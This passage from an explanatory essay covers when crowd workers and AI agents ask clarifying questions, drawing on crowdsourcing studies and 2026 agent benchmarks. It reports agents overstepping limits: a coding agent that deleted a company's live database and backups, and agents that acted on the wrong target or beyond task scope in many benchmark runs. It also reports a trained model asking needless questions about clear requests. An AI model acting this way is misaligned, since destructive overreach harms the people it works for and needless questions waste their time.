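| Question, then wait for the requester | 63% | 25 |
| Question, then go ahead | 41% | 13 |
| Edit, then go ahead | 40% | 10 |
| No way to ask | 39% | – |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the requester's reply. The two versions with a reply did about equally well. The two without one beat the version with no questions by a point or two at most, which could easily be chance.

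The paper describes the versions with a reply as "2.5 times more accurate", but the figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy can't have been 2.5 times as high, since 2.5 times 41% is more than 100%. The percentages fit 102 answers per version, or three for each task. On that basis, workers who waited gave 129 right answers and 75 wrong ones (odds of 1.72 to 1), while workers who went ahead gave 83 right and 121 wrong (0.69 to 1). The first odds are 2.5 times the second. Accuracy was about 1.55 times as high (63% against 41%), which is still a large improvement.

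More than a third of the workers' answers were wrong even when a requester replied to their questions within minutes. Some of these were probably ordinary mistakes, but a requester also can't fill a gap in the instructions that nobody asks about. Manam and Quinn expect accuracy to reach 100% once workers have cleared up all the ambiguities, but someone would have to notice each one first.

Manam and Quinn write that workers could identify most of the ambiguities but couldn't pick the right answer. The only counts they give are in the table, and none exceeds 25 of 65. These are probably counts of correct guesses, because the paper goes on to discuss why the guesses were so poor. If so, the paper gives no figure to support the claim that workers identified most of the ambiguities.

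Questions and edits led to similar accuracy but suited different people. Workers took a median of 140 seconds with edits and 192 with questions, and an edited page is shorter than the original plus a list of questions. However, many of the edits only rephrased a sentence or corrected its grammar, and the requester had to review those too, while the questions were mostly about real ambiguities.

### How a wrong guess spreads

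Manam and Quinn observed that when workers' guesses were recorded, correct ones helped later workers but wrong ones misled them, and the two effects cancelled out.

The design of the pages made this worse. The page with questions told workers that they "must follow any clarifications or advice given", so the next worker had to follow an earlier worker's guess about Harry Potter. In the editing versions, workers could reject somebody else's change, but they earned a bonus for accepting it. A worker who suspected that an earlier guess was wrong had little reason to go against it.

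Wrong guesses can mislead people even without such a rule, as Little, Chilton and colleagues found in *Exploring Iterative and Parallel Human Computation Processes* (2010). They paid Mechanical Turk workers 5 cents to decipher passages of very blurry text. Sixteen workers tried each passage alone, and another sixteen worked in a chain, each seeing the previous worker's guesses. The chains got 65% of the words right and the separate workers 62%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

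One chain of workers got stuck at 30% accuracy. The passage began "Please do not touch anything in this house", but by the eighth worker the transcription had become an invitation to ask for anything one needed. This made some sense, and the next eight workers barely changed it. Several people working alone read the same passage nearly perfectly, so the text was legible. A worker on another passage complained that it was hard to see anything but the words already filled in.

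Little and colleagues suggest running several chains side by side and continuing with the best one. For a brief, that would mean collecting guesses from several workers before adding any guess to the instructions. This should catch one worker's odd reading, but it won't help when most workers make the same wrong assumption, as many did with the pictures of dogs in the previous section. A simpler precaution is to label an unconfirmed guess as a guess, so later workers know they can question it.

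### Why most requesters would gain less

WingIt's gain of more than 20 points is close to a best case. Manam and Quinn played the requester, so the person reading the questions was available and knew every answer in advance. They had also planted about two ambiguities in each short task, which gave workers far more to ask about than a normal brief would. Workers also earned up to a quarter of their base pay for each question, while ordinary requesters paid nothing for questions. The bonus wasn't the only reason workers asked, though, since each additional ambiguity in a task was associated with about 0.8 more questions.

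The requester also had many messages to handle. Workers sent an average of 2.68 questions or edits in the versions with a reply, compared with 1.94 in the versions without one. The paper doesn't state whether this average is per task, but the sample size implied by its significance test fits that reading. That would mean about 91 messages for 102 answers in each version with a reply, or nearly four messages for every extra correct answer. A requester who needed only a hundred facts might reasonably prefer to look them up alone.

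All the versions with questions or edits required a guess, so the experiment also can't show whether a proposed answer works better than a plain question. A requester in a hurry might approve a plausible guess without thinking about it, while an open question would force them to decide. Manam and Quinn were unlikely to make this mistake because they had settled the answers before the experiment started.

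Four years later, Manam and colleagues named two problems with the approach when they presented TaskLint, their program for checking a brief in advance. Trusting workers' guesses could lead to wrong results, and reviewing the guesses required the requester to stay available until all the tasks were done.

### When asking pays

Whether a question is worth asking depends on how likely the guess is to be right and how much a wrong one would cost. Suppose the guess is right with probability *p*, a wrong guess causes a loss *L*, and asking costs *c*. Going ahead on the guess loses (1 − *p*)*L* on average. Asking costs *c* and, if the answer settles the matter, nothing more. Asking therefore pays when

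(1 − *p*)*L* > *c*

which is the same as saying that *p* is below 1 − *c*/*L*.

The WingIt figures give a rough estimate of *c*. Workers took a median of 173 seconds in the versions where they waited and 136 seconds in those where they went ahead. At 40 cents for 136 seconds of work, the extra 37 seconds are worth about 11 cents. If the requester takes 20 seconds to read the question and approve the guess, and values their time at $30 an hour, that adds 17 cents, bringing the cost of asking to about 28 cents.

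A wrong guess on a single lookup might cost 40 cents to pay a second worker and 17 cents for the requester to add the missing detail, or 57 cents in total. The table compares this with a job covering 400 film dates, in which one wrong assumption affects every row.

| Situation | Loss from a wrong guess | Cost of asking | Ask if the chance of a right guess is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lookup | $0.57 | $0.28 | 51% |
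| One lookup, with a full three-minute wait | $0.57 | $0.70 | Never worth asking |
| 400 dates in the wrong style, which a program can convert in three minutes | $1.50 | $0.28 | 81% |
| 400 dates for the wrong country, which workers have to look up again | $160 | $0.28 | 99.8% |
| The same, if the question costs the requester ten minutes' concentration | $160 | $5.28 | 97% |

The number of items matters most. A question takes the same effort whether its answer applies to one film or 400, so asking is usually worthwhile at the start of a large job and rarely worthwhile for a single quick item. A question also becomes less valuable as the job goes on, because its answer affects fewer remaining items. A worker should be quicker to ask about the country than about the date style, even if both are equally unclear, because only the style is easy to fix afterwards.

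The hardest part of applying the rule is estimating *p*. A worker who doesn't realize they are guessing, like the one who priced the iPhone in rupees, will estimate *p* at near 100% and go ahead, however large the possible loss.

Workers and requesters also stand to lose different things. The worker, who decides whether to ask, loses only the time spent waiting, while the requester pays for a spoiled batch. If the requester approves all work, a wrong guess doesn't reduce the worker's pay, and asking never earns them more. WingIt promised approval to workers who followed their own best guess, so without the bonus they would have had little financial reason to send a question.

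### Partial answers, busy requesters and other work

If an answer only raises the chance of a correct result from *p* to *p′*, its benefit is (*p′* − *p*)*L*. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a general form of this rule for AI agents. For each question it could ask, the agent works out the best action after each possible answer, then averages the values of those actions, weighted by how likely each answer is. The value of the question is that average minus the value of the best action available now. The agent asks the question with the highest value after subtracting the burden on the user, and stops asking when no question is worth that burden.

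This explains why uncertainty alone isn't a good reason to ask. A worker may not know whether the requester wants the American or the British release date, but if the film opened on the same day in both countries, the answer wouldn't change the work. Dong and colleagues criticise the common method of asking whenever confidence falls below a fixed level. That method would waste the requester's time here, and in other cases it could fail to prompt a question when the doubt is small but a wrong guess would have serious consequences.

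The idea of weighing the value of a question against the bother it causes is much older than AI agents. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) described LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's incoming email and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule an appointment. LookOut did nothing if the probability was low, asked the user if it was in the middle, and opened the calendar and filled in the details if it was high. The two thresholds depended on the circumstances. For instance, an unwanted calendar did more harm when the user was concentrating on something else, so LookOut required a higher probability before opening it.

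LookOut could also do nothing with little harm to the user, who could open the calendar without its help. A worker who has accepted a task is less free to do nothing, because returning the task means losing the pay and any time already put into it.

The simple rule also treats each question separately, but a requester with 50 workers, or a person with several agents, may get many questions at once. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models a group of agents that share one person. It separates how much a question disrupts the person, how long it takes to answer, and how much the delay hurts the work. Each agent can ask, search existing records, or continue with parts of the job that don't depend on the answer. In this model, no rule that ranks questions by looking at each task alone gives the best order for answering them, because the other agents wait while the person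 answers each one.

Whether an agent can keep working while it waits for an answer affects when it should ask. WingIt's workers either stopped and waited or went ahead on a guess, and a two-minute lookup leaves little else to do in the meantime. On a longer job, an agent can send the question early, work on something the answer won't affect, and have the answer by the time it needs it. Wang and colleagues show that an agent with other work to do can therefore benefit from asking sooner than an equally uncertain agent with nothing else to do.

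Searching first can save the requester an interruption, but each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the answer is in the records, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is. The first search has a 30% chance of success. After one failure, the next has about a 21% chance, and after two, about 14%, because each failure makes it more likely that the answer was never written down. At some point, asking is better than searching again. The agent can also keep searching after it asks, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first.

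### What workers write in a comment box

Most requesters never had a system like WingIt, but many added an optional comment box at the end of a task. Workers can't get a reply before they submit, so their comments are more useful for improving the brief than for helping them with the task. In *I Hope This Is Helpful*, Simons, Gurari and Fleischmann (2020) analysed the 1,064 comments that 577 of 1,623 Mechanical Turk workers left on one large job. The workers described 39,213 photographs taken by blind people, earning 55 cents for each set of five.

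Workers most often asked for examples of a good description, in 104 comments. The instructions listed things to avoid, such as opening with "a picture of", but one worker found them "really vague on how to start the description". In 19 comments, workers asked for feedback, partly so that they could do better next time. In 16, they asked what the pictures were for or requested other context that would show how much detail to include. Workers also asked about specific gaps, such as whether to mention colours or what to do with an object they couldn't identify.

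Workers also found rules that didn't fit the pictures. The page restricted full stops to keep them to a single sentence, and in 23 comments workers pointed out that they therefore couldn't write things like prices, web addresses and abbreviations. In 14 comments, they complained about the length rules, because eight words could be too many for a simple picture and one sentence too short for a complicated one.

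Simons and colleagues had run four pilot studies on random samples of the pictures, but the comments still revealed problems that the pilots had missed. As with the shop's emails, some difficulties are too rare to appear in a small sample. Keeping a comment box open during the full job takes almost no effort, and the researchers discovered new problems by reading the comments as they came in.

It is harder to tell what a lack of comments means. At five descriptions per photograph and five photographs per task, the photograph job comes to about 39,000 tasks, and workers left roughly one comment for every 37. In WingIt's versions with a reply, workers sent about nine messages for every ten answers. The planted gaps, the bonus and the prospect of a reply could all explain the difference. Nearly two thirds of the workers on the photograph job never commented, and anyone who was put off by the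 instructions and left didn't see the comment box. The counts therefore give a good idea of the kinds of problems workers had, but not of how common each one was.

Many comments were simply polite. Workers said thank you in 184 of them, and in 55 they said they hoped their work was helpful or was what the requester wanted. Some workers worried that their work would be rejected. One said they would do a single task and wait to see whether it was right before taking another.

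A comment box relies on the worker to raise a problem, but a requester can also volunteer the missing information with little effort. Salehi, Teevan and colleagues (2017), in *Communicating Context to the Crowd for Complex Writing Tasks*, compared several ways of doing this by how much effort they took from the requester and how much they helped workers. For an early draft, naming the biggest problem with the text took the requester little effort and was useful to workers. For later drafts, workers benefited more when the requester highlighted the passages that needed improvement.

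## Whether AI agents ask, and what asking gains

Crowd workers guessed mainly because they lost pay while waiting for an answer. AI agents lose no pay by waiting, but they often guess anyway. Researchers measure how often agents guess, and how much asking would have helped, by giving them briefs with deliberate gaps, much as Manam and Quinn did with the workers in WingIt.

### Removing information from a complete brief

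*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) started with complete tasks from three existing test collections: MCP-Atlas, in which agents work with a range of software tools; TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work at a software company; and SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of repairs to real programs. The researchers kept only tasks that agents could do, or at least make good progress on, with the complete brief, so if an agent failed with a shortened brief, the missing information was the likely cause.

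A language model split each brief into separate pieces of information and rated how much each one mattered and how easy it would be to guess. The researchers then deleted one or two pieces from each brief. The deleted pieces concerned the goal (who a summary was for), constraints (the budget for a flight), inputs (which dataset to use) or context (which team should get a report).

Deleting words from a brief can turn it into a complete brief for a different task, as when a request for all users aged 18 to 34 becomes a request for all users. Pu and colleagues therefore ran agents on the shortened briefs and dropped those that had become new tasks, which left 285. Without the missing information, the agents failed every time on 121 of these, got varying results on 94, and reliably filled the gap by themselves on 70.

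In the main test, the agents had a tool for asking questions, and another language model played the user. This simulated user had the original brief and the deleted information. It answered questions about the deleted parts and left everything else to the agent's judgement. The researchers could then compare how the agents did with the complete brief, with the shortened brief, and with the shortened brief plus the chance to ask.

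### How often five models asked

The table shows the share of attempts in which each model asked at least one question, and then the change in its success rate, in percentage points, when it could ask. Each model tried each task three times, and a task counted as solved if any attempt succeeded.

| Model | MCP-Atlas | TheAgentCompany | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73%, +31 | 48%, +7.1 | – |
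| Gemini 3 Pro | 63%, +26 | 18%, +4.8 | 12%, +4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97%, +32 | 87%, +6.5 | 81%, +22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73%, +32 | 79%, +5.9 | 11%, 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50%, +21 | 32%, +4.2 | 0%, −1 |

On MCP-Atlas, the models solved 87 to 100% of the tasks with the complete brief, 39 to 47% with the shortened one, and 65 to 78% with the shortened one plus the chance to ask questions. Asking therefore recovered 43 to 67% of the drop caused by the missing information. The true share may be a little higher. Three of the models scored 100% with the complete brief because Pu and colleagues picked only tasks that those models had already solved, and the models might not have solved them all a second time.

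The same model can ask often in one setting and rarely in another. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 79% of its attempts at office tasks but only 11% of its attempts at programming tasks. It may have asked less about programming because it could look for missing details in the code. Without questions, it had the highest success rate on the shortened programming briefs, at 79%. But asking raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 69% to 91%, so the code didn't contain all the missing details.

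GPT-5.2 also asked many questions that didn't help. Pu and colleagues divide the points each model gained by the number of questions it asked. On MCP-Atlas, this gives 0.17 for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.07 for GPT-5.2. Each point is one task out of 100, so across its three attempts Sonnet asked about six questions for every extra task it solved, and GPT-5.2 asked about 15.

The gain from asking also depended on what kind of information was missing. For Opus 4.5 on MCP-Atlas, asking added about 41 points when the task lacked a constraint and 43 when it lacked an input, but nothing when it lacked context. Without asking, the model had already solved 92% of the tasks that lacked context, although there seem to have been only about a dozen of them. Pu and colleagues also tried replacing details with vague words instead of deleting them. Agents often made a confident wrong assumption about a phrase like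 "the file", whereas a complete omission could be easier to notice.

An agent's instructions can change how much it asks. Pu and colleagues added a note to Sonnet 4.5's instructions describing the user either as a busy executive, whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure, or as someone waiting to answer. The note changed only Sonnet's instructions, not how patiently the simulated user answered. On MCP-Atlas, Sonnet asked 124 questions with the first note and 266 with the second, and its score for partial progress rose by 16.7 and 25.6 points respectively. The extra 142 questions added about one point for every 16 questions, compared with one for about every seven among the first 124.

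Some questions were also badly put. The fault that a language model grading them flagged most often was packing several questions into one. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), another test with a simulated user, agents that asked several things at once sometimes lost part of the reply or applied it to the wrong question.

### The model and the software around it

A model needs software, often called a harness, to run its tools and select the text it reads. Claude Code and Codex are harnesses. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested every combination of five models and four harnesses on 48 tasks. Each task came in a complete version and six versions in which the goal, the context or the rules were either ambiguous or missing. Each combination made three attempts at every version, for a total of 20,160 runs.

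Nobody answered the agents' questions in these runs, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped. When an agent had asked a question, they replaced its result with its average result on the complete version of the task. This assumes that one reply would have supplied all the missing information, so the estimates are generous. The table shows the results for tasks with missing information, in percent of runs.

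| Version of the task | Finished the task | Kept to the rules | Did both | Did both, with questions answered (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 36.6 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 29.1 |
| Rules missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

An agent without a goal gets stuck, which gives it a reason to ask. The estimated gain of 24 points means that agents asked in at least 24% of the runs where the goal was missing. An agent without the rules can finish the job without noticing that anything is missing, and the estimated gain of 3.2 points suggests that agents asked in only about 4% of those runs.

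The agents broke prohibitions that nobody had told them about, so it would be unfair to call the 0% carelessness. Still, requesters can't count on an agent's questions to reveal a rule they forgot to write down, so prohibitions belong in the brief even when other details can wait.

Huang and colleagues found that how often agents asked depended more on the harness than on the model. Averaged over the incomplete versions, agents asked in 26.6% of runs in a harness called NullClaw and in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in the other three. The standard deviation of the asking rate was 7.4 percentage points between harnesses and 3.9 between models. However, nearly all of the difference between harnesses comes from NullClaw.

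*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) concludes the opposite, that whether an agent asks depends mainly on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38% of runs in one harness and 45% in another, while DeepSeek V4 asked in under 2%. Codex-5.1-mini was an exception, asking in 32% of runs in OpenAI's Codex harness and 11% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after describing what it would do. Ji and colleagues suspect that the Codex harness makes asking easier by offering a dedicated tool for it.

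The two studies' results differ less than their conclusions, because in both, changing only the harness could roughly triple how often agents asked. Huang and colleagues have the better design for comparing the effects of model and harness, since they tested all 20 combinations and Ji and colleagues tested five. But the model clearly matters too. In the LHAW programming tasks, every model had the same tool for asking questions, yet they asked at rates from 0 to 81%. To find out whether a particular agent will ask, a requester has to test it, for example with a brief that omits an important detail.

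### Wrong targets and expensive mistakes

Ji and colleagues cite an account of a coding agent that, in 2026, deleted a company's live database and its backups while working on a test system for the company, PocketOS. The agent was capable of the work, but its instructions did not restrict it to the test system.

Ji and colleagues built UnderSpecBench to study mistakes like this. It has 69 families of system-administration tasks, such as deleting an old branch of a program's code or restarting a service. Each family has 32 wordings, which vary in how clearly they state the intended action (four levels), how clearly they identify its target (four levels) and how much damage a mistake could do (two levels). The files and tools stay the same, so any change in behaviour comes from the wording. The agents ran without anyone approving their actions.

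Five combinations of model and harness changed the wrong thing or did more than the task required in 27 to 46% of all runs, or 56 to 68% of the runs in which they acted. The table compares results for the clearest and least clear wording, and for small and large possible damage.

| What varied | Agent acted | Correct, when it acted | Wrong target, when it acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended action: clear → unclear | 72% → 59% | 51% → 29% | 32% → 50% |
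| Target: clear → unclear | 71% → 60% | 68% → 9% | 10% → 75% |
| Possible damage: small → large | 66% → 64% | 42% → 43% | 37% → 38% |

Unclear targets did by far the most harm. When a request mentioned "the old one" and several things fitted, agents usually picked a plausible candidate and went ahead. They asked more often as the target became less clear, perhaps because a list of candidates is easy to turn into a question. Vague intentions had a less regular effect on how often agents asked. Claude Code with Haiku asked in 30% of runs when the intended action was clearest, 63% at the third level of vagueness and 50% at the vaguest. Ji and colleagues think the vaguest requests gave the agent nothing definite to ask about.

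In deciding whether to act, the agents in this experiment responded somewhat to how unsure they should have been, but hardly at all to the possible damage. That is a problem under the rule described in the previous section, which says a worker should ask when the expected loss from guessing exceeds the cost of the question. Suppose an agent is 95% sure which database to delete, and a question would take up a dollar's worth of the requester's time. If restoring a test database costs $5, guessing loses 25 cents on average, and the agent should go ahead. If losing a live database would cost $10,000, guessing loses $500 on average, and the agent should ask.

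The agents also made the most mistakes where mistakes tend to be serious. They exceeded the task's proper scope in 14 to 38% of runs when the task changed one self-contained thing, and in 60 to 77% when it involved shared systems, such as the routing of live traffic.

This result may not generalise far, because the wording described only two levels of possible damage and the models were small or are no longer the newest. Stronger models may weigh consequences better. Sonnet 4.5 asked less when a note told it that the user was busy, so agents can take account of the burden of asking when they are told about it explicitly. An equally plain note about the damage a mistake would cause might also affect how often they ask, but neither study tested one.

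Until someone does, it is safer to name the exact target in the brief and to require approval for actions that are hard to undo. The weakness of approval is that people get used to giving it. Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of the permission requests they see.

### Training agents to ask

Models learn mostly from being rewarded for good answers, which doesn't teach them when to hold off on answering. Two studies from 2026 reward models for asking useful questions and measure usefulness by how much information the model gains from the reply.

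The measure comes from information theory. If an agent has several possible goals in mind, with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, its uncertainty in bits is

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

The information gain of a question is the uncertainty before the reply minus the average uncertainty after it. In the Harry Potter task, suppose the agent has settled on a film but doesn't know whether the requester wants the American or British release date, or whether to write the day or the month first. If all four combinations are equally likely, the uncertainty is 2 bits. If the agent asks which country, the answer leaves two possibilities, or 1 bit, so the question gains 1 bit. Asking "Can you tell me more?" gains nothing if the requester replies only that they want the release date.

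Asking about the date style also gains 1 bit, although a wrong style is much easier to fix than a wrong country. Information gain measures how much an agent learns about the goal, but not how much that information matters. An agent trained on this measure alone would have no more reason to ask about the live database than about the test one.

In practice, nobody can list every goal a person might have, so *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) used training tasks where the goal was known. It trained a small model only to decide, after each of an agent's actions, whether to ask the user something. The reward for a question was how much the user's reply raised the probability that the model gave to the true goal (strictly, its average log-probability per word fragment). Not asking earned zero, so a question that lowered this probability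 scored worse than not asking. The simulated user in training gave information only in reply to specific questions, because a user who explained everything at the first vague question would have taught the model to ask vague questions.

The researchers then paired the small model with five different agents on customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. Average success rose from 23.6% without questions to 27.3% when the model asked 1.2 questions per task. A larger model without the training asked 2.6 questions per task, and success fell slightly, to 23.0%. When the researchers forced the small model to ask more, success rose at first and then levelled off or fell.

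The gain of 3.7 points is small, but the agents had little to gain from asking in these tests. One of the five agents succeeded in 15.4% of tasks without questions, 17.8% with them, and only 18% when it had the user's complete intent from the start. Most of its failures were therefore not caused by missing information.

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trained models to answer questions about financial tables and other texts. One question asks for a company's operating loss carryforward, a tax figure, and the table has one for 2018 and one for 2019. Their method, CIGAsk, adds up three rewards:

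- **The answer.** The model gets up to 1 point, depending on how closely its answer matches the correct one.
- **The reply.** A fixed copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer with the user's reply and without it. The reward is 0.3 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two, within limits.
- **The decision to ask.** The model gets 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous question. It loses 0.3 for not asking about an ambiguous question or for asking about a clear one. Answering a clear question without asking earns nothing here.

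Suppose the fixed copy gives the correct figure a probability of 40% without a reply. The model asks "Which period are you asking about?", the user answers "2019", and the probability rises to 80%. The ratio of the two probabilities is 2, its logarithm is about 0.69, and the reward for the reply is about 0.21. If the model instead asks for "more context" and the user only repeats the question, the probability stays at 40% and the reward is zero.

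| What the model does with the ambiguous question | Answer | Reply | Decision to ask | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks which period, then answers correctly | 1 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 1.51 |
| Asks for more context, then answers wrongly | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Guesses correctly without asking | 1 | 0 | −0.30 | 0.70 |
| Guesses wrongly without asking | 0 | 0 | −0.30 | −0.30 |

The training procedure rescales the rewards before combining them, so the totals show which behaviour it favours but not the exact weights. The copy has to stay fixed because a model that scores its own questions while learning keeps changing the standard. When Li and colleagues let the model score its own questions during training, the average answer score fell from 0.795 to 0.607.

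The same model scored 0.581 instead of 0.795 after ordinary training on examples, and it never asked anything. Both added rewards contributed to the improvement. Without the reward for deciding to ask, the model asked for clarification on only 17% of ambiguous questions, down from 87%. Without the reward for the reply, it still asked for clarification on 76% of them, but its answers after asking were worse.

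The trained model also asked for clarification on 26% of the clear questions. In the dataset, 16% of the questions are ambiguous. Out of 100 questions, the model would ask about 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and 22 of the 84 clear ones, so most of its requests for clarification would be unnecessary. The same training led to far fewer unnecessary requests from a different model, Gemma 2, which asked for clarification on 81% of ambiguous questions and 3% of clear ones.

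Both methods need training tasks with a known goal or a known correct answer, and CIGAsk also needs labels marking which questions are ambiguous. The methods can teach an agent to draw out an intention the requester already has, but they cannot directly reward a question that helps a requester work out what they want.

### Questions from agents in everyday use

Laboratory tests include many deliberate gaps in information, so they don't show how often agents ask in normal work. The best public figures on that come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which looked at about 500,000 Claude Code sessions. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also asked more often than people interrupted it. The software company Cosmic gives those rates, for the most complex tasks, as 16.4% of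 turns for questions and 7.1% for interruptions, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent.

Only about half of Claude Code's stops were clearly about what the person wanted. It stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases and to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13%. Its other reasons included getting test results or other diagnostic information (21%), asking for passwords or access (12%), and getting approval (11%).

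The most common reason people gave for interrupting Claude, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. This suggests that Claude sometimes kept working when asking first would have made the interruption unnecessary, though in other cases it had probably just made a mistake.

Claude itself classified the reasons for people's interruptions and for its own stops, and Anthropic points out that Claude may not stop at the right moments. Product features, such as a mode for planning before work starts, may also account for some of the questions. The data can't show how often Claude guessed wrong without anyone noticing, which is what a requester would most like to know.

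A later report, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026. It gives no figures on questions, but it estimates who made the decisions. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, such as which approach to take or what counted as finished, and about 20% of those about how to do it. Claude made the rest. Each message from a person led to about ten actions by the agent on average, so a wrong assumption could affect several actions before the person next looked.

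These figures come from one company and mostly concern programming. They also predate the models that people were using by the end of 2026.

### Simulated users and busy people

LHAW and both training studies measured the gains from asking with simulated users that had the answer and were always available. A real requester may be in a meeting, may have forgotten the details or may never have thought about the question.

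Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured part of the difference between real and simulated customers in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They had 451 people play the customer in 165 customer-service tasks and compared them with 31 language models in the same role. The same agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Among people's messages, 29% were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and people were less polite. Simulated customers tended to supply names, order numbers and dates all at once, while people might say only that they needed help with a return.

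Even this comparison probably understates the problem, because the people were playing a customer from a written description, so they too had the answers in front of them. Zhou and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to programming or research tasks.

The error doesn't always go in the same direction. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), a similar study, found that simulated users made agents look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too bad on the hardest ones. Chance could explain some of this. The researchers classed a task as hardest if the agent had failed it all five times with a simulated user, and after a run that bad an agent will tend to do better on its next try, whoever the user is. The evidence is firmer that the choice of simulated user matters. The same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when one Claude model played the user and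 75.9% when a newer one did.

Developers of these tests check their simulated users, usually for accuracy. *AppWorld-UL* checked 312 simulated replies and found only four that were wrong given what the user was supposed to know. That supports the test's scoring, but an accurate reply can still be nothing like what a busy person would write. The simulated user in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) can at least reply that it doesn't know, but the paper notes that it never misremembers a fact, changes its goal or loses patience after repeated failures.

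Newer simulated users are harder to work with. Those in *UserSWE* (2026) may describe a software problem vaguely or insist on a wrong explanation of it. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains a simulated user to imitate 13 habits of real users, including withholding their criteria and not cooperating with questions. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), the simulated user brushes off a fifth of the questions with replies like "Just go with your best guess." Even so, when it could choose when to stop asking, an agent that weighed the value of each question answered correctly more often than the other methods compared.

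If people could answer only half of an agent's questions, and their replies to the other half didn't help, the agent would need about twice as many questions for each extra task it solved. By this rough estimate, GPT-5.2 would need about 30 questions per extra task on MCP-Atlas instead of 15, and Sonnet 4.5 about 12 instead of six. The requester would have to read all of them, including the ones they couldn't answer.

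Wrong answers are worse than no answers, because they may lead the agent to abandon a correct guess. They can also spoil an agent's training. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o as the simulated user with a very small model, only one of the eight replies they checked matched what the user was supposed to want. For instance, when asked which expense the user meant, the small model named research and development instead of selling and administrative costs. The agent that trained with this simulated user ended up asking for clarification on 46% of ambiguous questions instead of 87%. Conversely, an agent that trains only with perfect users may ask a tired shop owner about the date format and believe whatever the owner says.

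## Feedback on work in progress

A requester whose worker asks no questions can still correct a draft. Reading drafts takes time, but it lets the requester see where the worker guessed wrong without having to foresee the gap in the brief. Crowdsourcing researchers looked for ways to reduce that time, such as having workers judge their own work. Agents raise a further problem, because they may not keep following a correction over the next few messages, let alone in the next task.

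### When feedback comes, how specific it is and who gives it

*Shepherding the Crowd Yields Better Work* (Dow, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2012) sets out the choices a requester has in giving feedback. Timing matters because crowd workers often leave for another requester's task within minutes. They can still use feedback that arrives during the job, but somebody has to read the work as it comes in.

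Feedback also varies in detail. Workers usually got only an acceptance or a rejection, often days later. A personal comment is much more informative but takes effort to write each time. A rubric, a written list of criteria for judging work, lies in between. The requester writes it once, but it will miss anything they didn't think of.

Feedback can come from the requester, other workers or the workers themselves. Requesters know best what they want, but the curse of knowledge can affect their comments as well as their briefs.

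### Six product reviews

Dow and colleagues built a system called Shepherd to test two of these options. In May 2011, 207 Mechanical Turk workers each set out to review six products they owned, such as a games console. They earned $1.50 for finishing all six, regardless of the quality of their reviews.

One group wrote the reviews without any assessment. A second group assessed its own reviews after writing each one, using a rubric with ten statements, such as "I compared this product to others", and a rating from 1 to 9. For a third group, a member of the research team filled in the same rubric and added comments while the worker wrote the next review. Workers in the second and third groups could then revise their reviews.

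The same researcher rated all the reviews without knowing which group they came from. The ratings in the table are for unrevised reviews that workers wrote after their first assessment, so they show whether feedback on one review improved the next.

| | No assessment | Self-assessment | Expert assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers in the analysis | 49 | 20 | 36 |
| Average rating (1 to 9) | 5.69 | 6.35 | 6.01 |
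| Change in rating with each further review | −0.03 | +0.25 | +0.10 |
| Share of reviews revised | – | 24.8% | 56.5% |
| Final length, in characters | 541 | 599 | 672 |

Self-assessment raised the rating by about half a standard deviation and expert assessment by about a quarter. Both groups did significantly better than the group without assessment and didn't differ significantly from each other. But those comparisons treat every review as independent, although each worker wrote several. The overall test accounts for this, and the paper's figures give it a p-value of about 0.053, just above the 0.05 threshold that the paper reports it as meeting. Crowd workers also rated the reviews with the same rubric. Their ratings didn't differ significantly between the groups, though they were less consistent than the expert's.

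Differences in who stayed may also explain some of the gain. The analysis includes only 20 of the 67 workers who entered the self-assessment group. Many of the others were excluded because the researcher was on a break when their reviews came in, but some left early. As Dow and colleagues point out, weak workers may have quit when they realised that assessment meant extra effort. Their leaving could raise a group's average even if nobody learned anything. It is a less convincing explanation for why ratings in the self-assessment group rose by a quarter of a point with each review.

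Workers in all three groups had read the rubric's main points and seen examples of good and bad reviews before they began. The group without assessment had much the same information as the others but didn't improve. The gain seems to have come from applying the criteria to a review the worker had just written. A worker can agree that a good review compares the product with others, and notice only when ticking the boxes that their own review doesn't. Seeing the criteria again after every review may also have helped, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

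### What the expert's time bought

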